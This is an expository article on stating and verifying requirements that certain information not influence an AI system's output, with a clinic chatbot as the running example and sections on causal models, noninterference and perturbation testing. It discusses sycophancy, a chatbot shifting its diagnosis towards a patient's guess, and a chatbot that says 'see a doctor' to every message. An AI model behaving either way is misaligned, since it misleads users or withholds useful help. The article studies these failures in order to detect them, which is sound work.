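# Specifying and verifying information an AI system must treat as irrelevant

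## What does it mean to require that information be irrelevant?

An irrelevance requirement is a demand that a particular piece of information not influence a stated aspect of an AI system's output. A bank may demand that an applicant's ethnicity not affect a credit decision. A chatbot company may demand that the chatbot judge a proof the same way whether or not the user claims to have written it. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) points out that people who build and evaluate these systems mostly assume that features irrelevant to a question don't change the answer, and rarely test this assumption directly. A single answer almost never reveals a violation, so testing requires comparing what the system did with what it would have done given different information.

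### One question, four cases

Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot, and a patient types this:

> I'm a man of 40. Since Sunday I've had an itchy red rash on my forearm, with small blisters in streaks. I spent Saturday clearing weeds at my sister's. My train home was forty minutes late. I think it's shingles. What is it most likely to be?

Before the chatbot receives the message, the clinic's software adds a line from the patient's file: "Nurse's impression on Monday: scabies. Disregard this when answering." The clinic wants a second opinion, which is of little use if it relies on the first. Suppose also that the developer built the chatbot partly from old hospital records, including those of a woman who had a very similar rash. She has since demanded that the developer delete her record, and the developer has agreed.

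The most likely answer is a reaction to a plant, given the itch, the streaks of blisters and the weeding the day before. These details belong to the *relevant content* (R in formulas), the part of the input that the output may and should depend on. The *excluded information* (Z) is whatever must not influence the answer, and in this example it comes from four places.

The patient has mentioned his sex and his own guess. If his guess moves the chatbot towards shingles by more than the evidence warrants, that is *sycophancy*. The nurse's impression comes with an instruction to disregard it. The late train is a distractor, a fact that has nothing to do with skin. The woman's record is not in the message, so it can affect the answer only through what the chatbot learned from it, which *unlearning* aims to remove.

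### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that continues text. The text it receives, called the *prompt*, consists of the patient's message, the clinic's added line and anything earlier in the conversation. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

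Suppose for simplicity that each diagnosis is a single token. The model's probability distribution over answers might then be 80% for a plant reaction, 15% for shingles and 5% for scabies. *Sampling* means drawing one answer at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* adjusts them before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives roughly 96%, 3% and under 1%. Near zero, the model almost always gives the top answer.

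With the odds above and a temperature of 1, two runs on the same prompt would disagree about a third of the time, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of influence. An unchanged answer doesn't rule out influence either. If deleting "I think it's shingles" lowers the probability of shingles from 15% to 5%, the patient's guess had tripled it, yet at a low temperature the chatbot would have answered "plant reaction" both times.

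Researchers handle a model's randomness differently depending on their purpose. *The Patient Is Always Right* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) ran every simulated consultation five times and set the patient model's temperature to 0.8 so that its wording would vary while its belief stayed the same. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a collection of clinical texts with altered details, used a model to swap the patient's gender at a temperature of 0.5, with a fixed random seed so that others could reproduce the rewritten texts.

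The probabilities come from the model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers. *Training* adjusts those numbers a little at a time until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. The developer specifies the examples and the measure of error, but not how the model gets from input to output. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, stress that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one they get. Their stock example is a classifier that should tell cows from camels. Most photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so the classifier can do well in training by using the ground to tell them apart, and it then fails on a cow in the desert.

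Weights also make deletion hard. The woman's record slightly changed a great many of them, as did every other record, so the developer can't remove it by deleting a line in a file.

### Influence as a causal matter

"Influence" in an irrelevance requirement means causal influence, not correlation. Bell and Wang illustrate the difference with the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Tidal range and night brightness therefore rise and fall together, and one predicts the other fairly well, but changing the tide would not make the night brighter. A diagram of this has a *causal arrow* from the moon's phase to the tide and another from the phase to the brightness, but none between tide and brightness.

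An arrow gets its meaning from the idea of an *intervention*, which sets one thing by hand, overriding its usual causes and leaving everything else to run as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. Normally the knob and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. If somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, this intervention breaks the arrows pointing into the flame, so the flame no longer depends on the knob. The meat cooks differently, but the knob stays where it was, because effects travel only forward along the arrows. A randomised drug trial rests on the same idea, since a coin flip decides who takes the drug, overriding the education and insurance that would otherwise help decide it.

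Machine-learning researchers usually cannot intervene on their training data, which, as Bell and Wang note, is a static snapshot of the world. They can, however, intervene on the input to a finished chatbot. A tester can change "man" to "woman" in the patient's message, leave every other word alone and run the chatbot again, which takes almost no effort. The deleted record is harder to test because the equivalent intervention is to retrain the whole model without it.

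Suppose that most of the clinic's weed-clearing patients are men. The chatbot will then diagnose plant rashes more often in men than in women, so sex and diagnosis will be correlated in its logs. This doesn't violate the requirement, provided that each patient would have received the same diagnosis if the message had given the other sex. Equal rates don't show that the requirement is met, either. If being male made a diagnosis of shingles more likely for young patients and less likely for old ones, the overall rates for men and women could still match. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) make this point more generally in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*: a prediction can be statistically independent of a piece of information that is one of its causes.

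### The requirement runs one way

An irrelevance requirement forbids only an arrow from the excluded information to a stated aspect of the output. The chatbot may still register that the patient suspects shingles, tell him about the nurse if he asks whether anyone else has looked at his arm, and use his worry to choose a gentler tone.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires, for example, that the factual aspects of a response to an objective question not differ with how the user phrases the question. If the user also expresses a stance, the assistant may ask about it, acknowledge it or empathise with it, but should not change its own stance solely to agree.

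Confidentiality is nearly the opposite requirement. The same document has an example in which the operator orders the assistant never to use the word "delve" and to keep the order secret. That order must affect the output without being disclosed, whereas the assistant may disclose the nurse's note but must not let it affect the diagnosis. The two requirements are easy to confuse, and a chatbot that denied the note existed would be treating it as confidential when nobody had asked for that.

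Since other effects remain allowed, what a requirement rules out depends on which aspects of the output it names. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) consider prompts that differ only in the patient's race or gender, where the difference does not matter for the task. They want the responses to have the same conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Pronouns may differ, so "she can call tomorrow" and "he can call tomorrow" count as the same advice. Their requirement covers tone, whereas OpenAI lets the assistant empathise with a user's opinion. Both choices seem reasonable, because a sympathetic word about somebody's theory is harmless and a condescending explanation for women is not. A requirement that doesn't name the aspects it covers leaves open whether tone may change.

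An AI system also violates the requirement if it avoids an answer because the irrelevant information suggests it. If a chatbot avoids the word "scabies" because the nurse used it, her note has affected the diagnosis, just as it would have if the chatbot had copied her. If the symptoms had pointed to scabies, the right answer would have been scabies, and agreeing with the note would not have violated the requirement.

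### Three grounds for exclusion

There are at least three different reasons to require that a piece of information have no influence, and which reason applies determines what counts as a violation.

The simplest meaning is that the information has no bearing on the answer. Under Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it tends to make a fact more or less probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* gives the example of an accused thief whose favourite colour is blue, which supports no inference about the theft, barring very odd circumstances. It also describes a numerical version. If half the suspect population has type A blood, and the blood at the scene is type A, a match with the accused is twice as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, a ratio of 2 to 1. A ratio of 1 to 1 means the evidence is irrelevant. The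 late train has a ratio of 1 to 1, since the train is equally likely to be late whether the rash comes from a plant or a mite.

When this is the reason for the requirement, letting the information count is bad reasoning, and a perfect diagnostician would meet the requirement without being told to. The requirement no longer applies if its premise is false. For example, the delay would matter if the patient had spent those forty minutes on a platform freshly sprayed with insecticide.

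Relevance also depends on the question. The patient's sex has almost no bearing on a streaky rash after weeding, but the answer to a question about which medicines are safe may depend on whether the patient is pregnant. Benchmark builders have to sort cases accordingly. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) swaps genders in its clinical cases, but first drops those that mention pregnancy, ovarian or prostate cancer, hormonal markers and the like, because the swap would make them medically incoherent.

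Another reason to treat information as irrelevant is that a rule bars its use, even though it may be informative. The nurse looked at the arm, so her impression is evidence. A chatbot that used it might well be right more often but would still break the rule, so accuracy doesn't show whether a system complies. Similarly, Rule 403, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Legal Concept of Evidence* quotes, lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value as proof. Protected attributes such as sex and race often belong in this category too, since a lender may have to ignore them even where they would improve its forecasts.

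Rules of this kind often bar a particular use of a fact rather than the fact itself. Under the Massachusetts Court System's *Guide to Evidence Section 105* (2025), when evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, the court must, on request, restrict it to its proper scope and instruct the jury accordingly. The clinic could likewise bar the nurse's note from the diagnosis but allow staff to use it when deciding whether the patient should keep his sleeves down in the waiting room, since scabies is contagious. Forensic examiners also need limits on what they consider. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* takes the view that they should rely solely on information relevant to the task when they draw conclusions from physical evidence. A suspect's confession may be important evidence in court, but it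 is not relevant to comparing two fingerprints.

The last ground is that the system should never have had the information, as with the deleted record. Here the system is no longer allowed to know or mention it. If the chatbot can recite the woman's history on request, something has gone wrong even if no diagnosis ever changed. But the chatbot may still use what it would have learned without her record. If a thousand other records show that weeding causes streaky rashes, it may keep giving that answer. The system should be compared with a model that never saw her record, and the deletion may require its output to change.

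In real cases, the reason for treating information as irrelevant is not always clear. Bell and Wang discuss a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that learned to look at a metal token, which technicians place on the patient and which appears in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different spots, and its position helped to predict disease. By the 1-to-1 test, the token was relevant within those hospitals. Most people would still want it excluded, and Bell and Wang find four possible reasons in the research literature: a feature may be irrelevant to the task, may fail on new data, may be something no human would use, or may do social or ethical harm. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave the analyst to judge which dependencies count as spurious in each application. The data alone cannot determine what the system must ignore, so somebody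 has to decide and, ideally, record the reason.

The patient's own guess is the hardest information to classify as relevant or irrelevant. Manoranjan and colleagues sensibly avoid this difficulty by having their simulated patients add no new clinical information, so that any shift towards the patient's belief counts as sycophancy. But a real patient might write "I think it's shingles, it feels just like last time", and the similarity to last time is evidence.

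### Two ways to fail

A system can err by using information it should exclude or by ignoring information it should use. Demir and colleagues describe both errors in chatbots that have personal details about their users. Relying too heavily on the details leads to flattery or condescension, while relying on them too little produces advice too general to help anyone. OpenAI's document gives an example where ignoring a detail would be a mistake. A user asks who is on the Giants' roster, which could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan. If the assistant's memory records that the user follows the San Francisco team, the assistant should use that.

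Attempts to prevent one failure tend to produce the other. A chatbot strictly instructed to disregard the nurse's impression may also ignore the allergy she noted on the next line. One that has learned to discount stray facts may discount the mention of weeding because it looks like small talk. Training against sycophancy can make a model ignore a patient who corrects a real mistake. Crudely deleting the woman's record from a model may also remove its ability to recognise plant rashes.

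A chatbot that replies "please see a doctor" to every message satisfies every irrelevance requirement, because its answer does not depend on the patient's sex, his guess, the note, the train or anything else. A chatbot that picks its diagnosis by rolling a die satisfies them too. Both show *invariance*, which means giving the same output (or the same distribution of outputs) when the excluded information changes. The clinic also needs *selectivity*, which means ignoring information where it should not count while still using it where it should. To check for selectivity, a tester has to change the relevant content as well. If the tester replaces the weeding and the streaks with a painful band of blisters on one side of the chest, the answer should change to shingles, regardless of who suggested it first.

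## How can the requirement be stated precisely?

To check the clinic's requirement that the patient's guess not affect the diagnosis, a programmer needs to know how much of the reply must stay the same when the guess changes. If the chatbot samples its answers, the programmer also needs to know whether the answer itself must stay the same or only the probability of each answer.

We can write the chatbot as a function, Y = f(R, Z, U), where Y is the reply, R is the relevant content, and Z is the excluded information, here the words "I think it's shingles". U is the *seed*, which stands for all the random numbers the program uses to pick tokens. Together, R, Z and U completely determine the reply.

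The rule H takes a whole reply Y and keeps only the aspect that must not change, written H(Y). If that aspect is the diagnosis, "This looks like a plant reaction" and "I see why you're worried about shingles, but I'd blame the weeds" have the same H(Y). A clinic that also cares about condescension would choose an H that keeps both diagnosis and tone but drops pronouns.

H should keep aspects together if their combination matters. For example, a chatbot might toss a coin to choose between diagnosing shingles and a plant reaction, then refer men to a specialist only if the diagnosis is shingles and women only if it is a plant reaction. Both sexes would get each diagnosis half the time and a referral half the time, so a clinic that checked diagnoses and referrals separately would find nothing wrong, even though the chatbot would never refer a woman it diagnosed with shingles.

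### From identical answers to equal averages

The strictest of the usual conditions is the *same-seed condition*. For every r and u, and every two values z and z′ of the excluded information, it requires

H(f(r, z, u)) = H(f(r, z′, u)).

If the patient had kept his guess to himself and the random numbers had come out the same way, he would have received the same diagnosis.

The *equal-distributions condition* requires only that, for every r, each possible H(Y) have the same probability under z as under z′. The same-seed condition implies it, because the odds of drawing a given seed don't depend on Z, but it doesn't imply the same-seed condition. Suppose Z is 0 for a man and 1 for a woman, U is a fair coin that gives 0 or 1, and the chatbot computes Y = Z xor U, where 1 means shingles and 0 means a plant reaction. (*Xor*, "exclusive or", gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they match.) The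 chatbot then diagnoses shingles in men when the coin gives 1 and in women when it gives 0, so both get that diagnosis half the time and the distributions are equal. But for any given toss, changing the patient's sex changes the diagnosis, which violates the same-seed condition.

We can't expect exact equality from a language model, because almost any extra words in the prompt will shift its probabilities a little. The *ε-condition* therefore allows the distributions to differ by up to a small distance ε. A common measure of distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of answers. Suppose the chatbot's probabilities for a plant reaction, shingles and scabies are 90%, 5% and 5% without the patient's guess, and 80%, 15% and 5% with it. The distance is 10 percentage points, so the chatbot passes if ε is 0.1 and fails if ε is 0.05.

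Tolerances add up, though. If mentioning shingles and mentioning scabies each shift the answer probabilities by at most ε from those for the message without a guess, the probabilities for the two guesses can still differ by up to 2ε. A small ε also allows a large relative change in a rare answer. If the probability of "go to hospital tonight" rises from 0.1% to 1%, it changes by less than one percentage point, but ten times as many patients get the advice. A clinic that worries about such cases can limit the ratio of the probabilities instead.

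The *equal-averages condition* requires only that H(Y), scored as a number, have the same average over all patients under z as under z′, without comparing the two answers within each case. Suppose a tester takes 100 messages asking whether the patient needs to see a doctor today and changes "man" to "woman" in each, running the chatbot near temperature zero so that randomness doesn't affect the answers. For 15 patients the answer changes from yes to no, and for another 15 from no to yes. The average effect is zero, but the *flip rate*, the share of pairs on which the answer changes, is 30%. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) warn in *Counterfactual Fairness* that a constraint on the average is compatible with strong discrimination against half the population and in favour of the other half.

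Satisfying the ε-condition does not guarantee equal averages. A chatbot that raised the probability it assigned to shingles by one percentage point for every man would satisfy an ε of 0.02 but have unequal averages.

For a chatbot that samples its answers, the ε-condition is usually the sensible choice. The same-seed condition depends on how the program assigns random numbers to tokens. If the patient's guess prompts one extra sympathetic word early in the reply, the program uses different random numbers for every later token, so the diagnosis may flip under the same seed even though its probability hasn't changed. Kusner and colleagues considered a same-outcome version of their fairness criterion but preferred equal distributions. They found the stricter version less elegant and thought it unclear whether fresh random noise in each comparison should count as unfair.

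The same-seed condition is still useful. Whenever it holds, the distributions are equal, and near temperature zero the two conditions are equivalent. It also matters if someone can see the seed, because anyone who knows both the coin toss and the xor chatbot's answer can work out the patient's sex.

### Why independence is not enough

Statistical independence is symmetric, while the requirement concerns only Z's effect on the output. The output is independent of Z if knowing Z doesn't change the probability of the output. This may look like a simpler way to state the requirement, and it can be estimated from logs without running the chatbot again.

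Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago, when they wanted to keep secret ("high") information from users without clearance ("low") while letting information flow freely the other way. McLean (1990), in *Security Models and Information Flow*, points out that low information is independent of high information exactly when high is independent of low, so a criterion based on independence can't distinguish a leak from a permitted flow. In his example, a low user types a number, the system shows it to a high user, and the high user must type a different one. The two numbers are statistically dependent because they never match, but the influence goes only from low to high, so nothing has leaked.

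Keeping track of time only partly solves the problem. McLean gives the example of a system that must copy each value into a secret audit log before writing it to a public file. The log comes first and predicts the public file perfectly, but it doesn't influence the file, because both get their contents from the low user's command. He concludes that a real breach requires a causal dependency as well as a statistical one.

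The xor chatbot is the opposite case, since the patient's sex causes the answer but is statistically independent of it. The chatbot would satisfy both McLean's rule and a requirement of equal distributions. Whether its behavior is wrong depends on whether the clinic cares about the probability of each answer or about whether sex changes the answer for a given coin toss.

Galles and Pearl gave a one-way notion of irrelevance in 1997. Pearl (1998), in *papers available*, a note announcing new articles to colleagues, describes it as the claim that one variable has no effect on another once we fix a third. Bonet (2013), in *A Calculus for Causal Relevance*, defines it formally. In the notation used here, Z is *causally irrelevant* to H(Y) given R if, with R fixed at any value r, setting Z to z or to z′ yields the same H(Y). This must hold for every state of the background, including the seed,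 and no matter which other variables one also sets by hand.

The last clause makes causal irrelevance stricter than the same-seed condition if the variables include the chatbot's inner workings. Suppose the word "man" raises one internal score by 3 and lowers another by 3, and the diagnosis depends only on their sum. Changing the sex will never change the diagnosis. But if an engineer holds one score fixed and then changes the sex, the sum changes, which can change the diagnosis, so sex is causally relevant.

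Bonet also lists rules for reasoning about causal irrelevance, none of which allows swapping cause and effect. Under one rule, if Z has no effect when R is fixed, it still has none when further variables are fixed too. Statistical independence lacks this property. In the xor example, Z and U are independent, but once we know Y, we can infer either one from the other. Another rule is useful for testers. If the patient's sex doesn't matter whatever his guess, and his guess doesn't matter whatever his sex, then changing both together doesn't matter either, because we can change them one at a time.

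Irrelevance can also hold by accident. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) restates Galles and Pearl's notion of *stability*. An irrelevance is stable if it holds under every probability distribution that the causal model allows. The xor chatbot's equal odds are unstable because, with a coin that gives 1 in 60% of tosses, men get shingles 60% of the time and women 40%. The zero average in the example of the 100 patients is also unstable. If the 15 who lost their "yes" are mostly old, the average effect will no longer be zero in a town with more old people.

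### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer introduced *noninterference*, the security version of an irrelevance requirement, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does can influence what the second group sees afterwards. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) writes the definition with a function called *purge*, which deletes the commands of users who must not interfere. For any sequence of commands, every output that the protected users see must be the same whether the system runs the full sequence or the purged one.

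Purging Z is a different comparison from swapping one value of Z for another. Suppose the chatbot becomes more cautious whenever the prompt includes a nurse's impression, whatever it says. Replacing "scabies" with "shingles" in her note then doesn't change the chatbot's behavior, but deleting the note changes it a lot. The clinic should therefore treat "no note" as one of the values of Z.

The original definition covers systems whose inputs fully determine their outputs, as McLean notes. For a sampling chatbot, one either treats the seed as another input, which leads back to the same-seed condition, or compares output probabilities. The definition also assumes that the system's initial state holds nothing sensitive, as Purdue University's lecture notes *Noninterference* explain. That assumption fails for the woman's deleted record because the weights contain traces of it before anyone enters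 a prompt, so one has to purge the training data instead of the prompt.

Noninterference covers every possible sequence of commands, which is far too many to test. Rushby gives a way to prove it by checking single steps, called the *unwinding theorem*. To use it, one groups the system's internal states by whether they look alike to a protected user. Noninterference holds if look-alike states give that user the same output, the same command takes look-alike states to look-alike states, and a command from someone who must not interfere leaves the state looking the same to the protected user. It's unclear how anyone would group the internal states of a language model this way, because they are long lists of unlabeled numbers.

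### What would have happened to the same person

So far the tester could change Z without changing R. That is easy if Z is a sentence the tester can delete, but the patient's sex may already have shaped the rest of his message. If he had been a woman, he might have had a different job, spent Saturday differently and described the itch in different words.

Kusner and colleagues deal with this by writing a causal model and working out what its equations imply for the same person with a different attribute. In one of their examples, a company prices car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else.

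Suppose half the drivers belong to that group, and let Z be 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. Let B be aggressiveness, a background factor that the company can't observe, with an average of 3 and a variance of 1 in both groups. Let X = 2Z + B measure how red the car is, and let 4B be the true accident rate.

A company that fits the best straight line to predict accidents from the car alone gets Y = 4 + 2X. If it also uses race, it gets Y = 4X − 8Z, which equals 4B.

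Now take a driver with Z = 1 and X = 5. Kusner and colleagues find the counterfactual prediction in three steps:

1. Infer the background from what is known. Here B = 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Change the attribute, setting Z to 0 and overriding whatever caused it.
3. Recompute everything downstream with the same background. The car's score is now X = 0 + 3 = 3, and each formula gives a new prediction.

| Driver | Prediction from the car alone | Prediction from car and race |
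|---|---|---|
| As he is (Z = 1, X = 5) | 14 | 12 |
| Counterfactual (Z = 0, X = 3) | 10 | 12 |
| Race changed, car left alone (Z = 0, X = 5) | 14 | 20 |

*Counterfactual fairness* requires that the prediction for each person have the same distribution in the actual and the counterfactual case. The formula that leaves race out fails this test because the driver pays for four accidents that his aggressiveness doesn't explain. The formula that uses race passes because its race term cancels the effect of race on the car.

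The last row shows the result of a simple perturbation test, which is the reverse. The formula that doesn't use race passes, and the one that corrects for it fails badly. The test compares the driver with someone from the other group whose car is equally red, and that person would have an aggressiveness of 5. Kusner and colleagues make the same point more generally, saying that changing the attribute while holding the observed features fixed compares different individuals.

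Each comparison is right for a different requirement. A perturbation test treats everything it holds fixed as relevant content. Changing "man" to "woman" is therefore the right comparison if the clinic accepts that a patient's account of his weekend should count, however his sex may have shaped it. It is the wrong comparison if the clinic thinks that women understate pain in their messages because doctors have dismissed them before.

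The evidence seldom determines the background exactly, so the inference step usually gives a distribution over possible backgrounds, and the criterion compares the predictions averaged over it. Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from admission test scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex had biased both kinds of score. A predictor that used race, sex and all the scores had a typical error of 0.873, and dropping race and sex raised it to 0.894. Two predictors that met the criterion, under different assumptions about the background, were slightly less accurate, with errors of 0.929 and 0.918.

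The weak point is the causal model. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even when the data include experiments on every variable, so counterfactual assumptions are in general unfalsifiable. They recommend treating such a model as a provisional conjecture. In the red car example, a critic who thinks aggressiveness differs between the groups would derive different counterfactuals from the same records.

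### What the requirement implies for ordinary data

Veitch and colleagues apply the same idea to text classifiers. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if the excluded information had been z and all else had been equal. A classifier f is *counterfactually invariant* if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′, except in cases with zero probability. The definition doesn't include a seed because the classifier isn't random.

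Nobody ever sees both texts, so Veitch and colleagues looked for consequences that one can check in ordinary data. These consequences depend on whether the text causes the correct label, T, or T causes the text.

In a film review, the label causes the text, since the critic's opinion comes first. Let Z be the film's genre, and suppose that 80% of romance reviews are positive but only 40% of horror reviews are. A perfect classifier will then call 80% of romance reviews and 40% of horror reviews positive, so its output correctly depends on genre statistically. Invariance implies that the output is independent of genre *given the correct label*. Among truly positive reviews, the classifier must call the same share positive in both genres, and the same holds among truly negative reviews. If Y is the classifier's output and T is the correct label, this condition is written Y ⊥ Z | T.

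With product reviews, the text can cause the label. Let T be the number of "helpful" votes a review gets and Z whether it praises the product. Perhaps people who review books are more upbeat and people who read book reviews give more votes, so praise and votes are correlated because of the type of product. With such a common cause, and no bias in which reviews reached the dataset, an invariant predictor's output Y must be unconditionally independent of Z (Y ⊥ Z). If the correlation instead comes from how the reviews were selected, and praise is not otherwise related to helpfulness, the condition is again Y ⊥ Z | T.

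Fairness researchers call these two conditions *demographic parity* and *equalized odds*, and have long argued over which to prefer. Veitch and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the causal structure. The conditions generally can't both hold, and imposing the wrong one may fail to produce invariance or may discard useful information. For example, forcing the film classifier to give positive verdicts at equal rates would make it mislabel reviews it had labeled correctly.

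Both conditions are consequences of invariance, but they do not guarantee it. A classifier can satisfy the right one and still depend on Z, for instance because Z's effects cancel out across cases or because the data lack a value of Z that appears later.

### Informative is not the same as relevant

All of this assumes that someone has decided what Z is. Gardner and colleagues (2021) proposed a statistical criterion for language tasks, under which any correlation between a single word and the label counts as spurious and a good dataset should have none. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that single words are almost always informative, and that informativeness is a poor guide to whether they should matter.

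He builds a toy language of restaurant reviews. In one version, reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. If 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive, the word "pizza" is highly informative about sentiment. Yet replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, so a classifier should ignore the word.

The opposite also happens. Suppose reviews say that the food "was" or "wasn't" either "delicious" or "disappointing", and that all four combinations are equally common. Half of the reviews with "delicious" are positive, as are half of those with "wasn't", so neither word alone predicts the sentiment. But changing either one flips the sentiment, because this is xor again, with the negation in place of the coin.

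Words in this language are uninformative about the label only if everything balances perfectly. A larger grammar requires more of these balances, so in any real language practically every word carries some information about the label. Eisenstein concludes that one can't define spuriousness without knowledge of the subject. In his example, the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to who the actors are but needn't be independent of them.

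*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) challenges counterfactual invariance itself. For many features that researchers call spurious, changing the feature changes the correct answer, so a model that ignored them would be wrong. Negation is an obvious example. In datasets of sentence pairs where the task is to spot contradictions, crowd workers used "not" and "never" so often when writing contradictions that a model could score well by looking for those words. A model should still use "not" to work out what a sentence means, but shouldn't treat the word's presence as a sign of contradiction just because crowd workers tended to use it that way.

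### Allowing some routes

A *path-specific* criterion states such exceptions. It lists the causal routes by which Z may affect the output and forbids the rest.

Kusner and colleagues adapt a textbook case about admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Women applied more often to competitive courses, and their overall admission rate was lower. Suppose one course admits 60% of applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 80% of men apply to the easier course and 80% of women to the harder one, 52% of men and 28% of women get in. Sex has a large effect on admission, but only through the choice of course.

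Whether this 24-point gap violates an irrelevance requirement depends on how one views the applicants' choice of course. If they choose freely, one may allow sex to affect admission through the course and forbid only a direct effect. The test is then to change the applicant's sex while holding the course at its actual value, which in this example does not affect admission. If schools had steered girls away from the easier course, one might count the same gap as a violation, and the mathematics can express either view.

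Rushby addresses the same problem in security. His standard example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. The body of each message passes through an encryption unit, and the address goes around it in plain text so that the network can deliver the message. Information must reach the network, but only through these two channels. Plain noninterference can't express this, since the secret side does influence the public side. Under the corrected definition, a secret command may affect the public side only if one of the permitted channels acts between the command and its effect.

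Naming a channel doesn't limit what goes through it, and Rushby leaves that as a separate problem. A message body hidden in the address line would get out by a permitted route. The clinic has a similar problem if it lets the patient's guess influence tone. "It's probably the weeds, but do take your worry about shingles seriously" gives the right diagnosis in a kind tone, but may still lead the patient to treat shingles. If that matters, H(Y) has to include what a reader would conclude from the reply.

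### Saying what must still change

The chatbot that tells every patient to see a doctor meets all the conditions above, so a full specification must also state where Z may legitimately matter and what the output must still respond to. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the matching tests. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the label, while a sensitivity test makes roughly the smallest change that should flip the label.

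In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a compact way to write both kinds of demand. They argue that many failures of language models can't be seen in any single answer, so one should specify relations between answers. Each rule has the form "if the inputs stand in this relation, the outputs must stand in that one". The score is 0 if the rule holds and −1 if it is broken. Under their rule against sycophancy, two prompts that mean the same but reveal different user preferences must get answers that mean the same. Other rules require the answer to change. For example, if two statements contradict each other, a model that judges one true should judge the other false.

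The clinic could write its requirement about the patient's guess as a short list of such rules:

| If two messages differ only in this | Their replies must stand in this relation |
|---|---|
| The patient's guess, or whether he makes one | The probabilities of each diagnosis and each level of urgency differ by at most 2 points |
| The weeding and the streaks give way to a painful band of blisters on one side of the chest | The most likely diagnosis changes to shingles |
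| The patient adds that a doctor confirmed shingles last time and that this feels the same | The probability of shingles may rise |
| The patient asks why it isn't shingles | The second reply discusses shingles, with the diagnosis as before |

The third rule settles an awkward case by counting part of what the patient believes as relevant content. Anyone who disagrees could change that row without changing the others. If a pair of messages fits no row, the rules allow the system to respond to them in any way, whether or not the clinic intended that.

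The first rule compares probabilities because sampled answers can differ even when the guess has no influence. Pres and colleagues define their score on answers that the model samples separately for each input. Suppose the clinic's chatbot, with its odds of 80%, 15% and 5%, ignores the patient's guess entirely. Its separate samples will still often disagree, giving it an average score of −0.335. Only a chatbot that always gives the same diagnosis for a given case can score 0. That consistency may suit a clinic, but it requires less randomness as well as that the guess have no influence.

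Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy consistency rules in useless ways, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they would combine the rules with an ordinary objective that rewards helpful or correct answers. The chatbot that always says "see a doctor" fails rules that require its answer to change, but correct answers are still needed. If the second row required only that the diagnosis change, a chatbot that called every plant rash shingles and every case of shingles a plant rash would pass. The row avoids this by naming shingles, which requires somebody to know that shingles is the correct diagnosis.

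## What does a perturbation test show, and how should it be run?

To run a perturbation test on the clinic's chatbot, a tester copies a batch of patients' messages, removes the patient's guess from each copy, runs the chatbot on both versions and compares the diagnoses. The test takes little work because nobody needs to know which diagnosis is correct, but what it shows depends on how the tester builds the pairs, what they measure and what they compare the result with.

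Software engineers call this approach *metamorphic testing*. They use it when a program's correct output is unknown and impractical to determine, a difficulty that the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) calls the oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in 1998, and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) illustrates it with squaring. A tester who doesn't know the square of 17.3 can still check that the program returns the same number for 17.3 and −17.3. Once someone writes down such a relation, a computer can check it on millions of generated inputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) used 36 relations to run about 560,000 tests on three language models.

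In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues built CheckList, a similar tool for language software. As *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains, it includes invariance tests and *directional expectation tests*, which make a change that should change the prediction in a specified way. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

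One mismatch between the original and perturbed outputs proves a fault in a deterministic program, but not in a language model, whose output can vary between runs and may also change with any rewording of the input.

### Building the pairs

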